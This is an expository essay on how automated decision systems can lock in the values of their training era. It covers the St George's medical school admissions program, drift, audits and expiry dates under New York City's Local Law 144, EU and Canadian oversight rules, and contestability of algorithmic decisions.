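# Reviewing automated decision systems so that they do not lock in the values of their training era

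## How a learned decision rule takes on the values of its time

An automated decision system is software whose output makes, or materially influences, a decision about a person. Banks use such systems to grant loans, employers to sort job applications, courts to set bail, and hospitals to decide which patients come first. Each system applies a decision rule, which maps the facts of a case to a score or a decision. The rule may be a short equation, or it may be a language model, a very large program trained to predict text, which takes in a whole application file and returns a recommendation.

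Developers derive many of these rules from past cases. This saves labour and makes treatment more uniform, but it also ties the rule to the period that produced the cases. Value change is a change over time in what people hold to be right, important or acceptable. A loan officer whose views have changed can decide the next case differently, but a fixed rule stays the same until somebody alters it. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) write in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that norms human decision-makers used to interpret are now embodied in the system, so ethical deliberation has to happen when people design and deploy it.

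### Learning from old files

Suppose a bank holds files on 10,000 old loans. Each file lists the borrower's income, debts and years in the same job, together with a label, which is the answer attached to a training example. A label can be a recorded outcome (the borrower repaid) or a human judgment (a loan officer found the applicant suitable). A program gives each fact a weight, adds the weighted facts into a score, and compares the scores with the labels. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this until no further adjustment helps. The bank applies the finished weights to new applicants. A large model has billions of weights instead of three, but the procedure is much the same. In both cases, training improves the match with the old labels without checking whether those labels were good.

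The people who build and use the rule also make several choices that the files do not settle, and values enter at five points. The first is the choice of target, the quantity the rule is to predict. A hospital that wants to put the sickest patients first has no direct record of need, so it may use the cost of past treatment instead. That cost is low for anyone who was ill but could not get to a doctor, so the rule will rank such people as healthy. Predicting cost more accurately does not correct this error. Mökander and colleagues observe that most serious errors in these systems come from flawed requirements rather than faulty code, and a badly chosen target is a flawed requirement.

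A decision rule can also absorb the values of its time through the labels it is trained on. When the label is a human judgment, the rule learns the judge's outlook. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a legal analysis of data mining, argue that imperfect data let algorithms inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers. They add that data may simply reflect biases that persist in society at large. Recorded outcomes are therefore only partly safer as labels. If employers passed a woman over for promotion because of her sex, she had less money to repay her loan, so an accurate record of her default still reflects that discrimination.

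Input categories determine which differences between people the rule can act on. If a form asks for marital status, the rule can treat divorced and married applicants differently. Removing the question often does not help, because other facts can stand in for the missing one, as a postcode may for race. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Barocas and Selbst argue that data miners sometimes cannot separate the permitted criteria from the forbidden ones, because the permitted ones carry the same information.

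Every rule also makes mistakes, and somebody has to decide how bad a wrongly granted loan is compared with a wrongly refused one. Suppose the first does harm G, the second does harm R, and the applicant repays with probability p. Lending then has an expected harm of (1 − p) × G and refusing has an expected harm of p × R, so the bank does least harm by lending whenever p exceeds G / (G + R). If a default costs the bank nine times what it loses by turning away a good customer, the threshold is 9/10, or 90 percent. If the rejected customer's own loss also counts, and is twice the bank's, R rises from 1 to 3 and the threshold drops to 9/12, or 75 percent. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but the threshold depends on whose losses count, and a later generation may well decide that differently.

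The last place where values enter the rule is the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or a no. If harm were the only consideration, the formula would determine the cut-off, but institutions often set it by capacity, according to how many beds, places or interview slots they have chosen to pay for. The cut-off also affects how much a bias elsewhere in the rule matters, because a penalty of a few points can change the decision only for applicants whose scores are near the cut-off.

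### The admissions program at St George's

Most of these choices are unusually easy to see in a program used by St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s the school rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on their written forms alone and made offers to about 70 percent of those it interviewed, so admission depended largely on the first screening. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, found reading the forms slow and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. According to IEEE Spectrum's series *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote a program to mimic them. He adjusted the program by hand until its scores tracked the assessors', so it was not machine learning in the modern sense.

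*A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that by 1979 the program's gradings had reached a 90–95% correlation with those of the selection panel. (IEEE Spectrum gives the same figure as the share of cases in which the program and panel agreed, which is a different measure.) By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection. In effect, its target was the panel's approval, and its labels were the panel's grades. The comparison with the panel did not measure whether applicants would make good doctors.

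The national application form contained no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name and lost 3 on average for being a woman, according to IEEE Spectrum's account of the later findings of the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school. Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer at the school, recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* asking an administrator in November 1986 to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 for the man, who would have got an interview, to 37 for the woman, who would have been rejected. Higher scores were therefore worse, and the points that IEEE Spectrum describes as taken off were probably penalties added on.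 The 18-point difference equals the sum of the 15-point and 3-point penalties.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission, whose report, published on 25 February 1988, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The program must have marked down far more people than that, since it penalised women as well as applicants with non-European names, but most were presumably too far from the cut-off for the penalty to change the result. The Commission chose not to serve a formal non-discrimination notice. The school accepted that the allegations were proven, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). It revised its admissions procedures, dropped the program and offered places to three people it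 had rejected.

The penalties had stayed in use for about four years, partly because anyone who judged the program by the make-up of the school's classes would have found nothing wrong. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. Twelve percent of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), an article on race in British universities, reports that 37 percent of the non-Caucasian students had entered through clearing, the late round in which universities fill leftover places once exam results are out, compared with 11 percent of the Caucasian students. Those who entered through clearing had earned the grades and got in by a route that bypassed the shortlist.

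The administrator, William Evans, raised concerns about the program in 1984, and by Collier's account his line manager told him to keep the matter confidential. According to IEEE Spectrum, internal reviewers noticed the weights for name and birthplace but accepted Franglen's assurance that they came from earlier admissions data and would have only marginal effects. Younge reports that the school said it did not know the program contained a racial element and that no review had ever raised the point. These accounts are hard to reconcile. In either version, the school never held an audit in the strict sense, meaning a structured examination of a system against a stated standard by someone other than its builders. Mökander and colleagues would allow an organisation to audit itself, but they require the auditor to be operationally independent, and Franglen, who built the program, was vouching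 for his own work.

Rejected applicants could not intervene. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision while accepting the rule as correct. This is useless to someone marked down for her place of birth, which she cannot change. In contestation, affected people challenge a decision, or the rule behind it, as wrong, but they must first know that there is something to challenge.

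The editorial holds that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...". This is right about where the bias came from, but automation also applied the same penalty every year, whoever was on the panel. It also made the bias easier to expose. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had written its bias into a program, where investigators could read it. Later evidence fits that argument. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied in 1990 to the country's 28 medical schools, and found that a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. Two years after the Commission's report, selectors around the country still seem to have been reacting to names,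 with no table of points to show that they were doing so.

The program was already out of date when Franglen finished it, because the Race Relations Act of 1976 had prohibited this kind of discrimination in admissions. A rule learned from human judgments takes on the values of the particular people who supplied the labels, and here those people's values lagged behind their country's law.

### Changed cases, changed facts and changed standards

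Rules also become outdated for reasons unrelated to morals, and the usual accuracy checks catch only some of these causes. For example, a hypothetical lender has records showing that 95% of married borrowers and 85% of divorced borrowers repaid. It lends to both groups but charges a higher rate to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is below 90%.

Suppose that divorce becomes more common, and the divorced share of applicants rises from 10 to 40 percent. This is data drift, a change in the kinds of cases a system receives. The lender's overall default rate rises from 6 to 9 percent, but its forecasts for both groups are as accurate as before. Suppose instead that a recession hits single-income households, and only 70 of every 100 divorced borrowers now repay. This is concept drift, a change in the correct answer for the same kind of case, and here it happened because the facts changed.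 The lender will notice because it expected 15 defaults per hundred divorced borrowers and got 30.

Concept drift can also come from a change in the standard of judgment. Suppose there is no recession and 85 of every 100 divorced borrowers still repay, but the public comes to think it wrong to charge people more for having divorced. The right decision about a divorced applicant has then changed. But prediction error is the gap between the forecast and the label, which here is repayment, and a shift in moral opinion does not alter who repaid. The rule will therefore pass every accuracy test as well as it did when it was new. If x stands for the facts of a case and y for the label, data drift is a change in P(x), the frequency of each kind of case. Changed facts alter P(y | x), the probability of each label given the facts. A changed standard can leave both unchanged and alter only what people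 think the lender should do.

If the lender had instead trained its rule on loan officers' judgments, new judgments from officers who shared the new view would conflict with the rule, and the conflict would look like error. But somebody would have to collect new labels from people who had changed their minds. At St George's, the program was judged against the selection panel's decisions, so a panel with its old prejudices intact would have certified it as accurate year after year. Telling the kinds of drift apart therefore takes tests that measure more than accuracy. The lender's own conduct may also make the evidence harder to interpret, because the higher rate can itself push some divorced borrowers into default. That would be a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data from which it, or its successor, later learns.

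### Value lock-in

Value lock-in occurs when a system keeps applying a period's values after people have reasons to revise them, and there are obstacles to revising them. An outdated rule that anyone can correct in an afternoon is not locked in. At St George's the obstacles came mostly from people. Staff kept the matter confidential, the dean told Collier that he would not understand the program, and, according to IEEE Spectrum, many of their colleagues regarded the machine as unquestionable.

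An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the worry that automated systems lock in existing values to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had developed an early computer system for the Bank of America and who argued that computerisation let large institutions solidify their existing hierarchies. For language models, the term "value-lock" came later, from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which used it for the risk that technology built on these models "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". A language model learns to predict words, so its labels come from the text itself and depend heavily on who wrote it and when. The training data of GPT-2, an early model, came from pages linked on the discussion site Reddit. In a 2016 survey that Bender and colleagues cite, 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and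 64 percent were between 18 and 29.

Bender and colleagues argue that language models can miss the new norms and language that social movements produce. As Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia's volunteers covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and they also wrote or revised articles on earlier incidents. A model trained before the change has only the older framing, and even a later one may miss movements that the press ignored or reported only when they turned violent. Bender and colleagues thought it unlikely that even large corporations could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. This objection is weaker now that leading developers release new models every few months, but somebody still has to find text that captures the new framing and check that the model has learned it. There is also no neutral version to aim for. The #MeToo movement shifted ideas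 of what counts as sexually inappropriate behaviour, and they argue that any definition written into software will agree with some people's views and conflict with others'.

The philosopher William MacAskill brought "value lock-in" to a much wider audience and greatly broadened its meaning in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He had already used the term in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), and did not get it from Bender and colleagues. There it referred to the view that a coming technology will let people alive at the time maintain their values indefinitely and so control the future of civilisation. He mainly has in mind artificial intelligence that surpasses human intelligence. In the book, lock-in is an event after which a single system of values persists for an extremely long time. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that this conflates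 two quite different processes. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid deviation, or decentralised competition could make the "fittest" values the most common.

An outdated scoring rule in a bank can last because nobody examines it or because replacing it costs money. It does not need a world government or an evolutionary contest to persist, and a regulator or a court can still end it. The lock-in that matters for loans, jobs, bail and medical priority is therefore closer to what Bender and colleagues described. It is local and usually reversible, but it can do a good deal of harm before anyone reverses it.

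### Four views on prevention

The program at St George's ended by luck, because Collier happened to walk past an open office door while Evans was using the program. There are four competing views on how to stop such programs more reliably. Supporters of outside audits want independent examiners to check each system against a stated standard, and want its permission to operate to expire on a set date unless it passes again. Supporters of appeals and legal challenges would rely on the people a rule has wronged, who they say have the strongest reason to expose it. Others would build systems that developers update as values change, so that the rule follows current moral opinion instead of the opinion reflected in its first set of files. Still others would keep unsettled moral questions out of the software and leave them to people, who can reconsider with each new case.

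## The case for outside audits and expiry dates

Supporters of outside audits start from the incentives inside an institution, where hardly anybody gains by reopening a rule that seems to work. The manager in charge of the hypothetical lender's higher rate for divorced borrowers could put off a review every year without being prejudiced or even careless. A review would take staff time and require an outside fee this year. If it found nothing, the money would bring no visible return. If it found that the higher rate was hard to defend, she would have paid for a document that a claimant's lawyer could use, and the benefit of a correction would go to borrowers who never knew they were overpaying. Meanwhile, the accuracy figures look as good as they did when the rule was new.

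A date fixed in advance takes that choice away from her. It also makes the question less awkward to ask, because someone carrying out an annual review isn't accusing anyone. At St George's, by contrast, William Evans had to take his concerns to his own line manager.

The behavior of New York's public bodies, which had no deadline for review, seems largely to fit this argument. Thomas DiNapoli, the elected State Comptroller, audits public agencies. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* reports that his staff found that none of the state agencies they examined had regularly audited its AI systems for accuracy, bias or reliability. The state had issued a policy on responsible use in January 2024 but left agencies to interpret it. Only the motor vehicles department had its own oversight policies, and it exempted its facial recognition system from them.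 BABL AI sells audits and so has an interest in showing that they are needed, but the findings are the Comptroller's.

### How an audit proceeds

An audit begins with a choice of which system, decisions and period to examine. A badly chosen scope can determine the result in advance. An auditor who looked only at the make-up of St George's classes would have cleared the program, while one who looked at the shortlist would have had a fair chance of catching the problem.

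The auditor then needs access, and how much depends on the kind of audit. Mökander and colleagues distinguish code audits, which examine the source code, from functionality audits, which examine the reasons behind decisions, and impact audits, which examine the effects of outputs. Reading the code would have exposed Franglen's table of points within minutes. It would reveal much less about a language model, whose behavior depends on billions of weights, so an auditor has to rely more on the model's outputs. Mökander and colleagues also want some continuous monitoring of impact, because a system that keeps learning may behave differently after the audit.

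An auditor first needs a standard to test against. This may be a statute. In ethics-based auditing, which Mökander and colleagues defend, it is a set of principles that go beyond the law and that the organisation has adopted voluntarily. Where the law allows a lender to charge divorced borrowers more, a legal audit would pass the practice, but an ethics-based audit could fail it if the lender had adopted a principle that the practice breaks.

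The tests can be simple. The auditor can compare outcomes between groups, or compare forecasts with what later happened. She can also submit the same case twice with one fact changed, much as Collier did at St George's. For the lender, she would submit the same file with the applicant listed first as married and then as divorced, and compare the interest rates.

She then reports her findings, ideally with an estimate of how many people each fault affected. The effect of her report depends on whether the institution must correct each fault, justify it or withdraw the system before a deadline. Mökander and colleagues ask for less. They describe ethics-based auditing as a "soft" but formal mechanism, in which the auditor's main job is to prompt ethical deliberation and make sure the organisation has documented its choices. This may be enough for an organisation that wants to behave well and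 has lost track of its own software, but it would have had little effect on the dismissive dean at St George's.

The last step is for the auditor to return and check what the institution has done. In 2023, DiNapoli made recommendations about how New York City governs its own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that when his office followed up, the city had only partly carried them out as of April 2026. It had written definitions and set up a steering committee, but some risk assessments were still voluntary, and the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used.

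### What sets off a review

The simplest trigger for a review is a calendar date, which works even when nobody suspects a problem. Its weakness is that the rule keeps running if the institution misses the date.

A second trigger is measured drift. Credit analysts often use the population stability index. To calculate it, they subtract each group's old share of applicants from its new share, multiply the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old share, and add up the results. When the divorced share of the lender's applicants rises from 10 to 40 percent and the married share falls from 90 to 60, the index is 0.3 × ln(4) + (−0.3) × ln(0.67), or about 0.54. Analysts commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift, so the lender would reopen its rule. But if the public comes to think the higher rate unfair while the mix of applicants stays the same, the index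 stays at zero. Drift triggers therefore mostly miss changed standards, though they are good at catching changed cases and, if the lender also tracks defaults, changed facts.

A change in law can prompt a review of an automated rule as soon as the law takes effect. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois amendment, in force since 1 January 2026, that prohibits employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups when they make employment decisions with AI. An Illinois employer whose hiring tool used zip codes had reason to re-examine the tool then, even if no audit was due. This trigger would not have helped at St George's, where the law had changed before Franglen finished his program. It also usually comes late, since legislatures tend to act well after public opinion has changed.

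Unlike all of these, an expiry date makes it unlawful to keep using the system if everyone does nothing. The institution must renew its permission by that date, so the manager who kept postponing her review has a reason to book one. The drawback is that a useful system may lapse because an auditor was busy. An employer can go back to reading résumés for a month, but a hospital that suddenly loses its rule for ranking emergency patients may do worse without it, so a sensible expiry clause would also specify what staff should use in the meantime.

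How long permission should last depends on the cost of a review, how often values change, and the harm an outdated rule does. If reviews come every T years and values change at an unpredictable moment, an outdated rule runs for an average of T/2 years before the next review. Let C be the cost of a review, λ the number of such changes per year, and h the harm an outdated rule does in a year. The total yearly cost is then C/T + λhT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2C/λh). If a review costs $50,000, values change once a decade, and an outdated rule does $1 million of harm a year, the best interval is one year. If the harm is only $10,000 a year, the best interval is ten years. A single interval for every system is therefore crude, though easy to enforce.

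The formula assumes that reviewers always notice the change. If they notice it with probability q at each review, the average wait becomes T × (1/q − 1/2). When q is 1/2, the outdated rule lasts three times as long on average as it would if reviewers never missed the change. If the auditor's standard does not cover the value that has changed, q is zero, and reviewing more often does not help.

### Judgments about people that lapse

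Expiry dates can also apply to what a system has concluded about a person. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann, October 2026) proposes that inferences affecting someone's life should stay in use only for a specified period unless the institution reassesses them. It distinguishes an event, such as a conviction, from a judgment drawn from it, such as "high risk". The conviction remains a fact, but the judgment assessed the person at one time, and the person may have changed since. Under the proposal, a court could keep the record of the conviction while the risk classification lapsed. Officials who wanted to use a classification again would have to generate a new one that took account of the person's later conduct.

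Fenwick and colleagues also want to stop an old score from automatically supporting a new one. Suppose a bail system classes a man as high risk, and a supervision system uses that classification to have him watched more closely. The closer watch leads to more recorded breaches, which seem to confirm the first score. Fenwick and colleagues want somebody to examine the basis of the earlier score before it enters the later one, which would interrupt this feedback loop.

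Fenwick and colleagues argue for doing this in software because nobody can make a human judge stop weighing what she remembers, whereas engineers can build a model whose classifications expire unless someone deliberately regenerates them. Their proposal would also require the institution to show why an old record should still count. At present, a person may have to show why it should not.

Expiry dates on individual scores protect people who have changed, but they help less when the rule itself is outdated. If a bail rule treats unemployment as a sign of dangerousness and the public later rejects that assumption, a fresh score will still contain it, so the rule needs its own expiry date. Because a computer can regenerate a million scores overnight, expiry forces reconsideration only if somebody has to look at new evidence.

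### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has tried something close to this for hiring and promotion. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce on 5 July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in employment decisions, including early screening. The city's rules forbid employers to use such a tool if its last bias audit was more than a year ago. Employers must also post a summary of the audit results and tell candidates who live in the city that they use the tool.

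The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor, so Franglen would not have qualified. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, so employers have to find a suitable one themselves.

The auditor must calculate an impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, this is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 60 of 200 male applicants go forward, the men's rate is 30 percent. If 42 of 200 female applicants go forward, the women's rate is 21 percent, and their impact ratio is 21/30, or 0.70. US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact, and 0.70 falls below that threshold.

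Yet Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer must publish the 0.70, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected candidate might use the published figure under one of them. But an employer can satisfy Local Law 144 by publishing 0.70 every year. The expiry date depends only on the audit's age, so it is much weaker than the permission to operate that supporters of expiry dates have in mind.

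The calculations must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. The city's own worked example shows why the combinations matter. Black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.84, but Black men, compared with white men, have a ratio of 0.81. Native American women have the lowest ratio, 0.79, with 7 out of 17 selected. They make up less than 1 percent of the applicants, and an auditor may leave any group below 2 percent out of the impact ratios, though the summary must still give the group's numbers and justify the omission. This exemption has a statistical reason, since selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90, but it also means that the law requires the least scrutiny of the smallest groups.

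For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the ten highest scorers are all men. The two shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00, but an employer who interviews only the top ten will interview no women.

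An annual audit does not have to use recent data either. The law sets no time period for the records, although the department says that the audit should explain any limit on them. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit based entirely on other employers' applicants. Auditors also may not infer anyone's race or sex. This rule protects the quality of the data. But at a school like St George's, whose application form did not ask about race, it would have stopped an auditor from using surnames to measure the harm the program did by using them. The auditor would have needed invented test cases, which the city allows when there are too few real records.

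### Who checked the dates

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller judged the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

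Timko and Schmidt add, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The department had taken the 32 names from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed companies with published audits, so the comparison is useful for judging the department's reviews but provides very little information about employers who ignored the law altogether, who may well be the larger problem.

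Complaints could not make up for this, because most would not have gotten through. When state auditors posing as complainants called 311, the city's information line, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. The department received very few complaints about these tools over the two years, and nobody there had looked into why.

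The law made it unlawful to use a tool more than a year after its last audit, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the department did not routinely check whether employers had met the annual requirement or identify the dates of their audits. This is the most damaging finding for the argument about expiry dates, because an expiry date changes a manager's incentives only if she expects somebody to notice when it passes.

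The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor the annual requirement. It would not research the shortage of complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. The excuse about resources is now weaker. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has brought a more aggressive approach from the Federal Trade Commission. Fines under Local Law 144 can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer whose audit lapsed unnoticed for a year could in principle owe more than half a million dollars for a single violation.

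The evidence fits the view that the law failed because the city hardly enforced it better than the view that mandatory audits produce paperwork. The city never checked the dates, so it has not really tested them. Supporters of the second view can point to legislatures that seem to no longer want mandatory audits. Colorado has repealed its impact assessments, and Connecticut chose notices to applicants and employees over bias audits in a law that takes effect in October 2027. If weak enforcement was the problem, the remedy is to enforce the law, but the law would still not require anyone to act on a low ratio.

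### Monitoring in Europe and scheduled review in Canada

The European Union's AI Act relies on continuous monitoring by the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The provider must write a post-market monitoring plan, collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. For stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, this duty now takes effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already in use by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly.

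Continuous monitoring can catch a fault months before an annual audit would, but it is much weaker as outside review because the provider monitors its own product. Under the Act, when an independent body certifies a stand-alone high-risk system, the certificate expires after at most four years. But providers assess their own hiring, credit and triage systems before selling them, so those systems have no certificate to expire. Providers must also manage risks to fundamental rights, so their monitoring could in principle reflect a changed view of those rights, depending on what each provider chooses to put in its plan.

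Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last amended in June 2025, binds federal departments. Before launching a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and publish the results. Systems at the higher levels also need peer review before launch. The department must then monitor outcomes on a schedule. It must also review and update the assessment both on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, a combination that neither New York nor the EU quite requires. But each department decides how often to conduct the scheduled reviews, and one that misses its own date can go on using the system.

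### When the standard is out of date

All of these schemes face the same objection. An auditor can find only departures from the standard she applies, and that standard was also written at a particular time. If public values have changed since then and the standard hasn't been updated, each yearly audit will certify the old values, and the certificate will make them harder to challenge.

The audit calculations required by New York City's Local Law 144 cover sex, race and ethnicity. A hiring tool that marks down older, disabled or divorced applicants can still have an impact ratio of 1.00 for every group, provided that it marks them down at the same rate in each. The auditor also does not have to consider whether the tool measures something worth measuring. In one of the city's worked examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit". The auditor must compare the groups' scores, but does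 not have to examine what the employer's culture is or why applicants should fit it.

The city's rules define a category as one that employers must report on the EEO-1, a form on which companies give the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) figures on their workers' race, ethnicity and sex. This spared the city an argument over how to classify people, but it made the standard depend on federal decisions. In 2025, the EEOC withdrew the option of reporting employees as non-binary, according to Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026). On 21 July 2026, the commission proposed abolishing the reports altogether. In the EEOC's announcement (2026), its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that sorting all employees by race and sex every year conflicts with a legal requirement that employment practices be "colorblind". The commission voted 2–1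 on 8 December to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

Read literally, the city's definition covers only categories that employers are "required" to report. Once that requirement ends, the definition arguably covers nothing, and an auditor would have no groups to compare. The city had relied on a cross-reference to the federal list, but it will now have to choose whether to write its own list or adopt the last federal version.

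The usual reply is that a standard can be reviewed on the same schedule as the systems it governs. Canada's government, for example, undertook to review its directive every six months, and later changed the interval to two years. This does not lead to an endless chain of reviews, because one standard governs thousands of rules, and reconsidering a single public text takes far less work than reconsidering each rule from scratch. Auditors can also help. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance assurance, in which the auditor compares a system with an existing standard, from risk assurance, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about how the system works. An auditor doing risk assurance could report that the tool treats divorced applicants worse even though no rule required her to check for this.

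The reply is sound, but a scheduled review guarantees only that somebody raises the question. Lucas considers the federal categories outdated because they count people by race, while a defender of Local Law 144 would say that nobody can detect discrimination without those counts. A scheduled review would have brought up that disagreement without resolving it.

The city's rules set no such date. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, which may prompt a revision but does not require one. The council could go further and let the categories themselves expire after, say, five years. If it failed to renew them, no employer could obtain a valid audit, and within a year every covered tool in the city would be unlawful to use. That would give employers equally strong reasons to press for a new standard and to keep it weak.

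## The case for revision through appeals and legal challenge

Supporters of contestation argue that the people a rule harms usually notice an outdated assumption before the rule's owners do. The hypothetical lender's divorced customers pay a higher rate that their friends have come to think absurd, but its managers may not notice a problem because their forecasts are as accurate as ever. An auditor checks a system against a standard that somebody wrote earlier, whereas a divorced borrower knows what the rule has cost her and can object to it even if no regulator has ever thought of marital status as a problem.

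Courts have long revised old rules through disputes of this kind. An Idaho statute required judges to prefer the man when a man and a woman had equal claims to administer a dead relative's estate. The state argued, in part, that this spared judges the work of comparing the two. Sally Reed, whose son had died leaving an estate worth less than $1,000, lost to the boy's father under the statute and appealed. In *Reed v. Reed* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled in her favor and, for the first time, struck down a law for discriminating against women.

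Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people accept power as rightful partly because they can question a decision and have it reviewed impartially, with reasons they understand. This is a reason to allow challenges even when they catch no errors, because an accurate system can still fail to earn that acceptance.

### What a challenge disputes

Suppose a lender turns down an applicant and tells her that she would have qualified with $5,000 less debt. She is using recourse if she pays off that much and applies again, and contesting the decision if she argues that the lender should reverse it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call recourse forward-looking because it aims at a future decision, and contestability backward-looking because it aims at a past one. Recourse also assumes cooperation, whereas a lender facing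 a challenge may prefer that the applicant never finds any error in its decision. Advice written for recourse rarely helps her find one, because it concerns things people can change, while complaints of discrimination mostly concern things they can't, such as race or age.

Recourse can even keep an outdated rule in place. If couples put off divorcing to keep a cheaper loan, the lender hears fewer complaints and keeps its assumption about marriage.

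An applicant who contests a decision may claim that the lender misapplied its rule, for instance by treating her as divorced when she is widowed. A clerk can settle that by checking a certificate. She may instead accept the facts in her file but object to the rule itself, arguing that nobody should pay more for having divorced. To grant that claim, the lender has to abandon a practice it chose, probably for everyone. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. The lawsuit over his case challenged the rule itself, on the ground that the tests were irrelevant to the work and screened out people with certain mental illnesses.

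The most exact definitions of contestability cover only misapplication of the decision-maker's own standard. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) start from a lender that wants to lend to people who will repay, and that approves anyone whose probability of repaying exceeds a threshold τ. A refusal is "normatively contestable" if the applicant would have repaid. It is "epistemically contestable" if her true probability of repaying, given her true circumstances, exceeds τ, meaning the lender relied on a bad estimate or bad data. "Normative" here refers to the lender's own standard, not to what is morally right. Freiesleben and colleagues chose that standard deliberately, because most disputes never reach a court and a lender is more likely to give way to an argument from its own principles.

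That choice lets an outdated value count as correct for as long as the lender holds it. If a divorced applicant's chance of repaying really is 85 percent and the lender requires 90, she has no epistemic complaint, even if people now think it unfair to consider her divorce. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but they leave those grounds to other researchers.

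Huang and Grote define contestability more broadly, as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. This evidence need only be strong enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. They would let an applicant contest an outcome because it depended on an inadmissible characteristic. But a characteristic is inadmissible only under some legal, institutional or moral framework. Where the law still lets lenders consider divorce, the applicant first has to win the argument about the framework.

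### Why an explanation may give no ground for a challenge

Many systems can produce a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the facts that would have altered the result. Suppose an applicant earning $39,900 is refused a loan and learns that she would have got it with $40,000. She may reasonably think that she and someone earning $40,000 deserve the same answer. If she is right, the lender is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the other applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that explanations of this type, even when combined with sound intuitions, reveal an error "somewhere" near the applicant without showing that her own decision was wrong. The intuition may also be unsound, since similar people sometimes should be treated differently, as when a lender distinguishes a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

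Huang and Grote are a little more hopeful, because a counterfactual such as "if you had been white, you would have got an interview" could by itself justify a demand for review. But such a counterfactual is hard to obtain. Many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, and an employer that chooses which to disclose can truthfully tell the candidate instead that another internship would have helped.

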